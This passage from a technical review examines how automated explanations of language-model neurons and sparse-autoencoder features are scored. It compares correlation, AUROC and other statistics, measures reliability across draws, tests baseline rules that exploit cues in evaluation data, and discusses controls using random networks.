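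They applied this test to groups of neurons whose explanations mention numbers, verbs, times or locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in each layer or group of layers by OpenAI's explanation scores, at random, and by how strongly each neuron's activation was associated with the relevant tokens in the test prompts. For each ranking, they swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on of the neurons.

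Ranking neurons by explanation score did about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks. It did better on numbers, but still far worse than ranking by token association. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most associated with the concept produced 80% of the causal effect. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task tested.

These results are evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit. They are weaker evidence against correlation as a statistic, since the successful ranking also measured association between activations and a concept. That ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts, while OpenAI's scores came from other text and from explanations with many different wordings. A high explanation score also means only that the explanation fits the neuron, which may have little influence on a particular task.

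### How much the strongest activations matter

Ablation can test whether the weight that correlation gives to strong activations matches their causal effect. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in the classifier's accuracy and loss on every image. They then calculated how much of the total change came from the images that activated the neuron most.

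The second column below shows their results. The other two columns are calculated for exponentially distributed activations. One gives the share of impact we would expect if impact were proportional to activation. The other gives the share of the variance, which determines how much weight these images have in a correlation.

| Most activating images | Measured share of impact | Share if impact is proportional to activation | Share of variance |
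|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 32.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 33.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.7% | 74.0% |

The measured shares are close to those expected if impact is proportional to activation. If real activations are roughly exponential, which this match doesn't prove, correlation gives the top 10% of images about twice as much weight as their impact warrants, and the top 0.03% nearly eight times as much. Statistics that ignore activation strength give the strongest images too little weight, because the top 0.2% of images have more than seven times the average impact.

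Ablation results also depend on how the effect is measured. For a small change in activation, the change in loss is roughly proportional to that change, while JSD is roughly proportional to its square. Ablation scoring with JSD therefore weights large errors much as correlation does, whereas the absolute change in loss would give them less weight. So agreement with ablation supports correlation's emphasis on peaks only if squared error is the right measure of the damage.

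Oikarinen and Weng also used simulation to compare methods of explaining neurons. SigLIP estimates the probability that a concept is present in an image, and the simulated activation is a weighted sum of these probabilities, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski. The simulated activations are not in the neuron's units, so ablation needs a fitted scale and offset. Their weighted explanations had ablation scores more than three times those of earlier methods, which mostly describe the top activations. This supports explaining the whole range of activations, although their method chooses its weights by minimising squared error, which gives it an advantage on both correlation and ablation.

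### FADE's four measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that no single number is enough, and evaluate each description on four:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts that fit the description. Clarity is |2 · AUROC − 1|, where AUROC compares the unit's activations on these texts with its activations on random natural texts.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates whether natural texts, drawn from both high and lower activations, express the concept. After dropping the partial cases, responsiveness is |2 · AUROC − 1| for activations on texts with and without the concept.
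- **Purity.** This is the average precision of the activations on the same rated texts, treating the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction.
- **Faithfulness.** The evaluator multiplies the unit's activation by various factors while the model writes. If R₀ is the share of outputs that express the concept with the unit at zero, and R is the highest share at any factor, faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀.

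FADE reverses the usual roles of explanation and unit, so its "precision" is what we have been calling recall. Purity falls if the unit fires strongly on texts without the concept, which the description fails to cover. Low purity therefore means that the description is too narrow or that the unit has several meanings. FADE also takes the absolute value in clarity and responsiveness, so a unit that the concept suppresses can score as well as one that it activates.

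Puri and colleagues applied these measures to descriptions that Choi and colleagues (2024) had generated for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In a random sample of neurons, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. New descriptions for the same neurons, written from their top-activating texts, had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues think this is because Choi and colleagues had trained their explainer on descriptions optimised for simulation scores, which reward clarity more than the other two measures.

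This is the most direct evidence here that selecting by simulation score can fail to improve other measures of fit. But purity is measured by average precision, whose chance level is the share of texts that express the concept. If the top neurons had more specific descriptions, fewer of the rated texts would express them, and purity could fall even if activations separated those texts from the rest equally well. The small gain in responsiveness is consistent with this explanation, since responsiveness uses the same texts but doesn't depend on that share.

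Faithfulness tests whether an explanation describes a neuron's effect on the model's output rather than when the neuron fires. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods and may signal that the next word should start with a capital letter. The explanation "periods" would correctly describe when the neuron fires and would have a high correlation, but amplifying the neuron might produce more capital letters and no more periods. Low faithfulness would then be no reason to doubt the correlation.

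*Semantic Regexes* (2025) adopts all four of FADE's measures, while *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores input and output separately. Its output score measures whether a judge can use the explanation to distinguish texts written with the feature amplified from texts written with other features amplified. Its input score counts an explanation as correct if texts written from it activate the feature more, on average, than neutral texts do. A broad explanation can pass this test easily. For a feature that responds to "don't stop", the explanation "the word stop" would pass if even a few of the texts contained that phrase.

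## How rankings change on real features

Two scores that rank features or methods differently usually come from different tasks as well as different statistics. Studies normally score simulation with correlation, and detection with accuracy or AUROC. If one autoencoder scores higher on simulation and another scores higher on detection, the cause could be the statistic, the task or chance. Isolating the effect of the statistic requires computing several statistics from the same predictions.

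### The same predictions under two statistics

Chen did this for two simulators on 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL. One was GPT-4, whose token-by-token predictions OpenAI published in 2023. The other was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. Using the same explanations, Jev rated every token of the same texts on a ten-level scale. Its prediction for each token was the probability-weighted mean level.

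| Statistic | GPT-4 | Jev | Neurons on which Jev is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, mean | 0.160 | 0.197 | 256 of 400 |
| Pearson correlation, median | 0.099 | 0.169 | |
| Within-text correlation (r_w), mean | 0.143 | 0.165 | 242 of 400 |
| Spearman correlation, mean | 0.083 | 0.074 | 180 of 400 |

Jev leads on Pearson correlation, and GPT-4 leads slightly on Spearman. Chen treats the Spearman difference as unproven because a test on the number of neurons each simulator scored higher on gives p = 0.051. But the mean difference is 2.2 standard errors from zero, so it may well be real. The reversal was clearer when Jev used a four-level scale instead. It then led GPT-4 by 0.031 on Pearson and trailed by 0.016 on Spearman, and both differences were statistically significant.

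Pearson measures how well each simulator predicts firing better than Spearman does here, because Spearman gives so much weight to the order of barely active tokens. But the lead of 0.037 overstates Jev's advantage at finding the right tokens. About 0.027 of that lead comes from predicting which texts have high average activations, and only 0.010 comes from predictions within texts.

Jev's lead over GPT-4 is nearly twice as large in the median as in the mean, which suggests that GPT-4's mean depends more on a minority of neurons that it simulates well. The standard deviation of the difference across neurons is about 0.12, three times the mean lead. In a pilot with 40 neurons, Chen found no significant difference.

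Jev had one apparent advantage over GPT-4, because its input included the whole text while GPT-4's included only the tokens up to the one it was predicting. Hiding the later tokens from Jev on 100 neurons lowered its score only slightly, from 0.185 to 0.182. Chen could not rule out that Jev's training data included OpenAI's published activations.

Chen also gave Jev detection and fuzzing tasks on 50 SAE features from GPT-2 small, and scored each set of answers in two ways:

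| Task | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.803 | 0.893 |
| Fuzzing | 0.797 | 0.949 |

Jev is about equally good at the two tasks by balanced accuracy, but clearly better at fuzzing by AUROC. Chen used a probability of 0.5 as the cut-off for a "yes", which affects only balanced accuracy. If 0.5 is a poor cut-off for fuzzing, Jev could rank the fuzzing items well and still lose balanced accuracy.

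We can put a lower limit on that loss. Let J be the largest gap between recall and the false-alarm rate f at any cut-off. The curve whose area gives AUROC plots recall against f, so it never rises above f + J or above 1. The area under it is then at most

1 − (1 − J)²/2

An AUROC of 0.949 therefore requires J to be at least 0.68, so balanced accuracy at the best cut-off is at least 0.84. This lower bound also holds for averages over features because it is a convex function of AUROC. The fixed cut-off thus lowers Jev's balanced accuracy on fuzzing by at least 0.04.

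That is enough to change how Jev compares with other scoring models. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and explanations, stores fuzzing verdicts for the same 50 features. Their balanced accuracy is 0.790 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.841 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jev appears to match Llama at the fixed cut-off, but could match Gemini at its best cut-offs. The second comparison slightly favors Jev, because its cut-off for each feature would be chosen using the test items themselves. Neuronpedia stores no probabilities for the other models, so the same adjustment isn't possible for them.

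### Simulation against detection and fuzzing

Changing the task can change a ranking even if the statistic stays the same. Paulo and colleagues prefer detection and fuzzing to simulation partly because they consider recognising inactive text the more important skill. They estimate that fewer than 0.01% of the relevant passages activate a given SAE feature. They also write that researchers traditionally run simulation only on activating examples. That claim is too strong, since top-and-random samples include random text.

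Detection doesn't remove the bias towards recall that EleutherAI attributes to simulation. In the earlier "stop" example, detection only slightly penalized an explanation that was wrong half the time it applied.

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations with several methods to see how far the tasks agree. The scores were clearly positively correlated overall, but simulation agreed most closely with fuzzing and much less with detection. Fuzzing and detection both use accuracy, so the choice of statistic can't explain this difference. Simulation probably agrees more with fuzzing because both depend on identifying the right token, while detection only requires identifying the right passage.

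Simulator errors cause some of the disagreement. The correlations rose slightly when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well explanations of 81 features fitted about 700 passages. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With 81 features, a 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.72, so the order of these three is uncertain. Surprisal and embedding scores did much worse, at 0.34 and 0.32, probably because the scoring methods are weaker. Paulo and colleagues say that surprisal scoring needs improvement and that they under-investigated embedding scoring. Both methods use AUROC, but this probably doesn't explain their lower correlations, since AUROC equals balanced accuracy for yes/no answers.

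Paulo and colleagues' comparison of ways to write explanations shows how a method's rank can depend on the test. One method showed the explainer only a feature's top-activating texts, while others sampled from the whole range of activations. Explanations from the top texts were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weaker activations, and their average accuracy was lower on both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would have hidden this weakness.

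The result might also change if the scores reflected the natural firing rate. As an invented example, suppose explanations from the top texts have a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and explanations from the whole range have 0.75 and 0.05. Balanced accuracy favours the whole-range explanations, 0.85 to 0.79. But if one passage in a thousand activates the feature, correlation favours the top-text explanations, 0.13 to 0.10. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so this reversal would be due to the statistic and its weighting.

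A feature's rank can also depend on whether its explanation describes the feature's inputs or its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring, which changes a feature's activation while the model writes and measures how much more predictable the explanation becomes given the resulting text. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature in that layer makes the model write words associated with reputation, but its inputs have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. The comparison used separate explanations for inputs and outputs, so the explanation changed along with the task and the statistic.

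### How much depends on the draw

Before interpreting any disagreement between scores, we need to know how well a score agrees with itself. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for four scores on SAE features in two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. The scores were simulation with Pearson correlation, detection and fuzzing with AUROC, and FADE's purity with average precision. For each score they changed one part of the procedure at a time:

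- **Corpus:** the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, or C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten texts from a feature's 100 most activating.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

They summarize the results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. They call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Each cell gives the Pythia result first, then the Apertus result.

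| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03; 0.16 | 0.15; 0.41 | 0.08; 0.02 | 0.12; 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02; −0.05 | 0.18; 0.07 | 0.35; 0.16 | −0.01; −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57; 0.44 | 0.75; 0.85 | 0.30; 0.13 | 0.48; 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86; 0.93 | 0.82; 0.93 | 0.24; 0.27 | 0.65; 0.85 |

A low value for corpus may be legitimate, because a feature can respond to something common in code but rare in Wikipedia. A low value for draw is harder to justify, since all the texts come from the same list of strong activations. One Pythia feature received exactly the same explanation in three draws, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

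Fuzzing has the highest values for draw, although van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable under every condition. Its values for wording are by far the lowest. Fuzzing scores average about 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5, and differ little between features, so small errors can change a feature's rank.

Coarse scores add to the problem. Detection and fuzzing prompts ask for yes/no answers, so with ten active and ten inactive texts, the detection score can change only in steps of 0.05. Within each draw, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, about one step. The algebra feature's detection score may have stayed at 0.65 in all five draws partly because the scale is too coarse to show small changes.

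The mean scores in each draw reveal a different kind of instability:

| Draw | Simulation: Pythia | Simulation: Apertus | Detection: Pythia | Detection: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

The simulation means range from −0.12 to 0.52, although Van der Ben and colleagues say that mean scores are stable across most conditions. Independent errors on more than 150 features would mostly cancel and leave differences of only a few hundredths. The five draws also rank in the same order in both models, which share no features. Something in the procedure must therefore have shifted the scores of all the features together. Each draw may have used the same random seed for every feature, and so picked texts from the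 same positions in each feature's list.

This shift lowers the intraclass correlation because the version used for draws counts a shift shared by all features as noise within each feature. We can remove the shift using the published means and standard deviations if we assume that every feature appears in all five draws. Simulation's reliability then rises from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus, while detection's hardly changes from 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. Most of the gap between the two scores therefore comes from the shared shift, though the reliability of both remains poor.

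A shared shift can't change which features rank highest within a draw, but those rankings were also unstable. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw shared an average of about 0.3 features with the top ten of another draw, compared with 0.4 for random selection. The overlap was about one feature for detection and two for fuzzing. Detection's coarse scale produces many ties, so its top ten also depends on how the ties are broken. When only the wording of the explanations changed, the top tens shared about seven features for simulation and nine for detection.

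Averaging over draws would increase reliability. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k independent draws as kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one draw. To reach a reliability of 0.75, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Simulation would need about 21 and 70, even after removing the shared shift.

Correlation can rank features far more reliably than van der Ben and colleagues' results suggest. Chen used it to score 49 features of GPT-2 small on two sets of texts, then compared halves of each set to estimate how strongly that set's ranking could correlate with another ranking. The limits were 0.93 and 0.89. The two rankings actually correlated at 0.73.

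Differences in the test texts may explain much of this contrast. Chen's texts included some on which the feature was inactive, and Jev made a prediction for every token. Van der Ben and colleagues drew only from each feature's strongest texts, which leaves out the easiest distinction, between active and inactive texts. They describe their simulation score as a token-level correlation, but with the prompt they print, the model gives only one number per text. If they used that prompt as printed on ten texts, predictions unrelated to the activations would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.33. The standard deviations they report across features in each draw range from 0.21 to 0.35.

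Even with Chen's more stable scores, choosing between explanations of the same feature was difficult. Neuronpedia had two or more explanations for each of the 49 features, and the same explanation scored best on both sets of texts for 36 features. When Chen compared two halves of the same set, the best explanation differed for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other. Explanations of one feature are often similar, so a sample large enough to rank features can be too small to choose between their explanations.

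### Which autoencoder comes out ahead

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three designs of sparse autoencoder. Standard SAEs penalize having many active features, while BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed average number active per token. Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller sets of features nested within the full dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. The last row below shows the BatchTopK SAEs again, with their scores from the experiment on explainers when Gemini Flash wrote the explanations.

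| Autoencoder | Simulation: Pythia | Detection: Pythia | Simulation: Apertus | Detection: Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.508 | 0.700 |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.619 |
| Standard | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.618 |
| BatchTopK, explainer experiment | 0.740 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.617 |

On both models, the design with the lowest simulation score has the highest detection score. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. On Pythia, Matryoshka's d relative to Standard is −0.44 for simulation, 0.01 for fuzzing and −0.10 for purity. For detection it is about 0.19, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, so Matryoshka scores lower than Standard on simulation but higher on detection.

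The reversal on Apertus is larger. The effect size for BatchTopK against Matryoshka is about −0.47 for simulation and 0.71 for detection, if the groups are of similar size. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all the effects on Apertus as small, which doesn't fit their table of means.

The last row of the table gives a strong reason to doubt that Matryoshka SAEs generally do better on correlation and BatchTopK SAEs on AUROC. In the explainer experiment, the Apertus BatchTopK SAE scored 0.672 on simulation and 0.617 on detection, almost exactly what the Matryoshka SAE scored in the comparison of designs. The corpus, explainer and scorer were nominally the same in both experiments, so comparing the BatchTopK SAE's own scores across the two would show the same reversal.

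The choice of features is a likely cause. Each experiment sampled its own features, and some had very few activating texts. In the Pile, for example, only 130 of 244 Apertus features had ten such texts. Scores based on fewer texts vary more, and in each of these reversals the group with lower simulation and higher detection scores also has a much larger spread on both. Computer code shows the same pattern, with the lowest simulation mean of the four corpora on Pythia (0.567) and the highest detection mean (0.688). A shortage of texts would explain the larger spread, but not why the simulation mean is lower while the detection mean is higher.

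The designs differ in dictionary size and firing rate as well as architecture. On Apertus, the Matryoshka SAE has a smaller dictionary than the others. About 6% of the Standard SAE's features are active on a given token, compared with 0.24% for BatchTopK, so its average firing rate is about 26 times as high. As the earlier analysis showed, such a difference in firing rate can affect some statistics much more than others.

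Van der Ben and colleagues' main conclusion is that choices in the procedure account for more variance than the design of the autoencoder. They estimate that the draw accounts for 50% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and the design for 2%. The design's largest share is 15%, for detection on Apertus. These percentages exclude variance from stable differences between features.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets the sum of four procedural sources against a single architectural one. Features in different SAEs also have no counterparts, so the effect of a design can be measured only through its mean score, whereas a new draw can change each feature's score separately. Those changes largely cancel in a mean over 250 features. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.02.

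Errors shared by all features are a bigger problem for comparing designs, because averaging over more features doesn't reduce them. On Pythia, the mean simulation score differed by 0.65 between draws of the same SAE, compared with 0.15 between the best and worst designs. Using the same draw for every design might cancel much of this error, but the only way to check whether it does is to repeat the comparison over several draws.

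### Statistic, task or noise?

Noise limits how closely any two scores can agree. If their errors are independent, their correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For single draws on Pythia, the estimated reliabilities are 0.12 for simulation and 0.18 for detection, so the limit is about 0.15. Two scores this noisy would rank features almost independently even if they measured the same thing, so their disagreement isn't evidence that the tasks or statistics reward different explanations.

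The scores that Paulo and colleagues compared must be more reliable than this, because a score can correlate at 0.6 with human ratings only if its reliability is at least 0.36. Their finding that simulation agrees more with fuzzing than with detection is therefore better evidence of a real difference between tasks.

Chen's evidence for an effect of the statistic alone is the best, because the predictions are identical. Changing the statistic can reverse one simulator's modest lead over another, or change which task a scorer seems better at. The reversals between autoencoder designs are larger, but the task, the statistic and possibly the kind of features all changed together, so we can't tell how much of those reversals is due to the statistic.

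A more direct test would be to calculate AUROC, balanced accuracy and F1 from the predictions in OpenAI's published data and count how often two neurons change order. Chen recomputed GPT-4's correlations from those predictions, and they matched the published scores on all 400 neurons. Testing whether the statistic changes which explanation is chosen would also require simulations of several explanations for each neuron. For SAE features, the test would need new simulations on samples with enough near misses to tell a broad explanation from an accurate one.

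## Baselines that never read the explanation

Evaluators usually compare a score with blind guessing, which averages 0.5 on balanced accuracy and AUROC and 0 on correlation. The baseline is less obvious for other statistics, such as plain accuracy. *SAEBench* tests each feature on ten random sequences and four activating ones. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.71.

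A rule can also beat guessing by exploiting how the evaluator built the sample, without using the explanation or even the text. Chen searched public evaluation data for such rules and found several that scored higher than language models that had the explanation.

### The centre of the crop

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing runs in which a language model judged 20 active examples and five inactive ones per feature. Each active example is a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation. Across 500 random GPT-2 small features, that activation falls on the centre token in 91.3% of active examples.

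The fuzzing code marks every token with at least 30% of the example's maximum activation, so active examples nearly always have a mark at the centre. For inactive examples, it picks positions at random but resets the random seed for each one, so the marks fall in the same places on every inactive example of a feature, and almost never at the centre.

A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 1,001 stored runs. The language models average 0.838 on the same runs, with 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B.

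Choosing another statistic would not expose the problem. Suppose the rule accepts 19 of the 20 active examples and rejects all five inactive ones:

| Statistic | Always "yes" | Centre rule |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, AUROC | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| Pearson correlation (r) | undefined | 0.890 |
| F1 | 0.889 | 0.974 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.8 | 0.96 |

Always answering "yes" scores no better than chance on balanced accuracy and AUROC, though it can score well on F1 and plain accuracy. But the centre rule scores high on every statistic, because nearly all its answers are correct.

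### How much the marks give away

The number of marks is almost as informative as their position. Inactive examples average 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9, because the code bases the number for inactive examples on all of a feature's active tokens, including weak ones that it leaves unmarked in active examples. A rule that answers "yes" unless an example has the usual number of marks for inactive examples in that run reaches 0.969.

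Chen's limit on balanced accuracy, ½(1 + D), applies to any rule that uses only the marks. D is the total variation distance between a property's distributions on active and inactive items. If P₊(s) and P₋(s) are the shares of active and inactive items for which the property has the value s, then

D = ½ Σ |P₊(s) − P₋(s)|

Suppose 40% of active examples have one mark, 40% have two, 10% have three and 10% have four, while every inactive example has four. D is then ½(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, and the limit is 0.95. The rule "yes unless there are four marks" reaches that limit, with a recall of 0.9 and no false alarms.

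The same distance also limits AUROC, because recall can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than D at any cut-off. By the argument used earlier for Jev's fuzzing scores, AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − D)²/2. If D is 0, both limits are 0.5. Chen proposes making D 0 by giving each inactive example the marks of a randomly chosen active one, but has not built such a test set.

The cue differs between datasets. Delphi, in the table below, is EleutherAI's software for explaining and scoring features. Chen used it to build new examples, so there are no stored verdicts to compare against.

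| Fuzzing data | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Centre token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Centre token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default settings | 25th of 32 tokens not marked | 0.978 | |
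| Delphi, default settings | Number of marks | 0.944 | |

The Gemma windows are longer and not centred on the peak, so the position cue is gone but the count cue remains. Delphi no longer centres its windows by default, but it always marks the 25th token of an inactive example.

These results come from a single-author preprint, and the Gemma figures cover only 12 features. Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code after inferring which version produced them. If the code had instead placed the marks on inactive examples at random, about a fifth of those examples would have a mark at the centre. The centre rule would then score 0.880 against 0.838, and it would beat the language models on 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not a statistically significant majority (p = 0.16). The count rule doesn't depend on this inference.

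### Simulation without an explanation

Centred crops also let a baseline get high simulation scores without reading the explanation. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere gives a mean correlation of 0.732 with the true activations of the 500 features. In an idealised set of 25 windows, 20 would have one equally strong activation at the centre and five would have none. The rule would be wrong only on the centre tokens of those five, and its correlation would be 0.889. It scores lower on real features because their activations vary in strength and spread to neighbouring tokens.

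Two simulators that read the explanation scored lower than the centre rule, which does not. On the crops for 49 of the first 50 features in the same SAE, the mean correlation was 0.478 for Jev, 0.386 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.72 for the centre rule. These features are a separate set from the 500.

OpenAI's neuron data has a different cue, which is that each neuron's file lists its five top-activating texts before the random ones. Predicting 1 on every token of the first five texts and 0 on the rest gives a mean correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. An oracle that predicts each text's true mean activation on all of its tokens scores 0.288. This is the mean of η, the ceiling derived earlier for predictions that are constant within each text.

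The oracle needs the true activations, so it can't be used as a simulator. Chen thought of the first-five rule only after seeing the data. Still, a pooled correlation of 0.2 on these texts is not by itself evidence that a simulator can find the active tokens.

### Whether the scorers use the cues

A rule can outscore a language model even if the model doesn't use the same shortcut. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts in OpenAI's files, for example, so its 0.160 can't come from that order. Jev's 0.197 on the same neurons is also below the first-five rule's score, but it falls to 0.017 when each neuron gets another neuron's explanation, so nearly all of Jev's score depends on having the right explanation.

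There is less evidence on fuzzing. In the stored runs for the first 50 features, three language models each judged 11 active examples without a mark at the centre. The centre rule rejects all 11, but each model accepted nine or ten. The models also rejected all five inactive examples with a mark at the centre. This suggests that they weren't following the position cue, though 16 examples per model is a small sample.

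The count cue is harder to rule out, because the models did somewhat better on features where the count rule did better, with Spearman correlations of about 0.3. Features that fire on a single distinctive word could also produce this pattern, because they would be easy for both the models and the count rule.

A model trained on such data can learn the cues. Chen trained a small text encoder to predict which tokens fire in Neuronpedia's crops, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same encoder trained without any explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of that score. A small simulator trained on existing evaluation data may therefore get much of its score from these cues rather than from the explanations.

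### Windows cut at random offsets

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token windows from ordinary web text for the same 49 of the first 50 features. For each feature, five windows contained an activation at a uniformly random position, and five were random text. The centre rule's mean correlation fell to 0.003. The best single position for all features, chosen after seeing the results, scored only 0.015.

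| Simulator | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both simulators use the explanation. Jev scores 0.331, which also beats the 0.166 scored by an oracle that knows each text's mean activation. The within-text part of Jev's score is 0.285 and the between-text part is 0.045, so most of the score comes from finding the right tokens.

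Building such windows can introduce a new position cue. GPT-2 has unusually large internal values at the first position, which a special beginning-of-text token normally occupies. When Chen left that token out, the first real word received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation.

Jev's mean score fell from 0.478 on the original crops to 0.331 on the new windows, with lower scores for 44 of the 49 features. The new windows remove the cue, but they are also longer and include a larger share of random text, which may account for part of the drop.

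A lower level does not necessarily change which features rank highest. Chen preregistered a test that would find harm if Jev's ranking on the old crops agreed more with the centre rule's ranking than with Jev's own ranking on the new windows. The test did not find harm, because the Spearman correlation with the centre rule was 0.51, below the 0.73 reported earlier between Jev's own two rankings. However, the test could have missed a moderate reordering. In simulated rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected harm only once the crop's influence reached a weight of 0.6.

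Cunningham and colleagues' results on random fragments alone fit a similar pattern. Scores were lower, but SAE features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers. In both cases, the comparison between methods held up better than the absolute scores.

### Features of networks that learned nothing

An explanation can also deserve its high score and still reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before training. For others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either randomized the embeddings (the vectors that represent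 tokens at the model's input) or kept the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

The team used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE, and measured AUROC on fuzzing and detection. In many settings the trained and random models had similar AUROCs, well above the control, which stayed near 0.5. The paper shows the averages only in charts. For the largest model, Papernotes' summary gives fuzzing AUROCs of 0.79 when trained, 0.87 to 0.88 with random weights and 0.50 for the control, but these figures are unconfirmed and the summary omits the layer. In the paper's examples from that model, the AUROCs for 16 features of the trained version range from 0.625 to 0.993.

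Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random one-layer models by their explanation scores. The gap between trained and random versions narrowed in larger models.

A random network can have explainable features because it still gives each word a consistent representation. One feature from an untrained network fires on "trainers" and another on "papers", and an explanation that names the word predicts the activations well. The high AUROC correctly measures the quality of the explanation, but it doesn't show that the feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction, and don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

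Heap and colleagues' results also don't show whether another statistic would separate trained networks from random ones. One feature from a random network fires on "Fest" in "Comic Fest", but its explanation describes parts of proper nouns, surnames and foreign words in general. Such a broad explanation can have a high AUROC if few of the inactive examples have marks on names. On natural text, its correlation and F1 would be very low. Heap and colleagues reported neither statistic for the explanations, so it isn't known whether broad explanations are more common for random networks.

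The trained and random networks did differ in entropy, a measure of how many different tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues computed it as −Σ pₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, so it is 0 if one token accounts for everything. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The trained models also had some features that responded to many tokens and still had high explanation scores.

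Heap and colleagues used delphi for scoring. If their version had the mark cues that Chen found, a scorer that exploited them should have beaten 0.5 even with the control's useless explanations. Llama did not beat 0.5, which suggests that it was reading the explanations.

Randomising the SAE instead of the model gives similar results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values, and these SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Tests of a feature's effect may be harder to pass. Paulo and colleagues found that random directions had no interpretable effect on a model's output, even in late layers, while SAE features in those layers did. But not every causal test separates trained SAEs from partly random ones. The causal-editing test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*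 gave 0.73 for the partly random SAEs and 0.72 for the trained ones.

### Controls to report with a score

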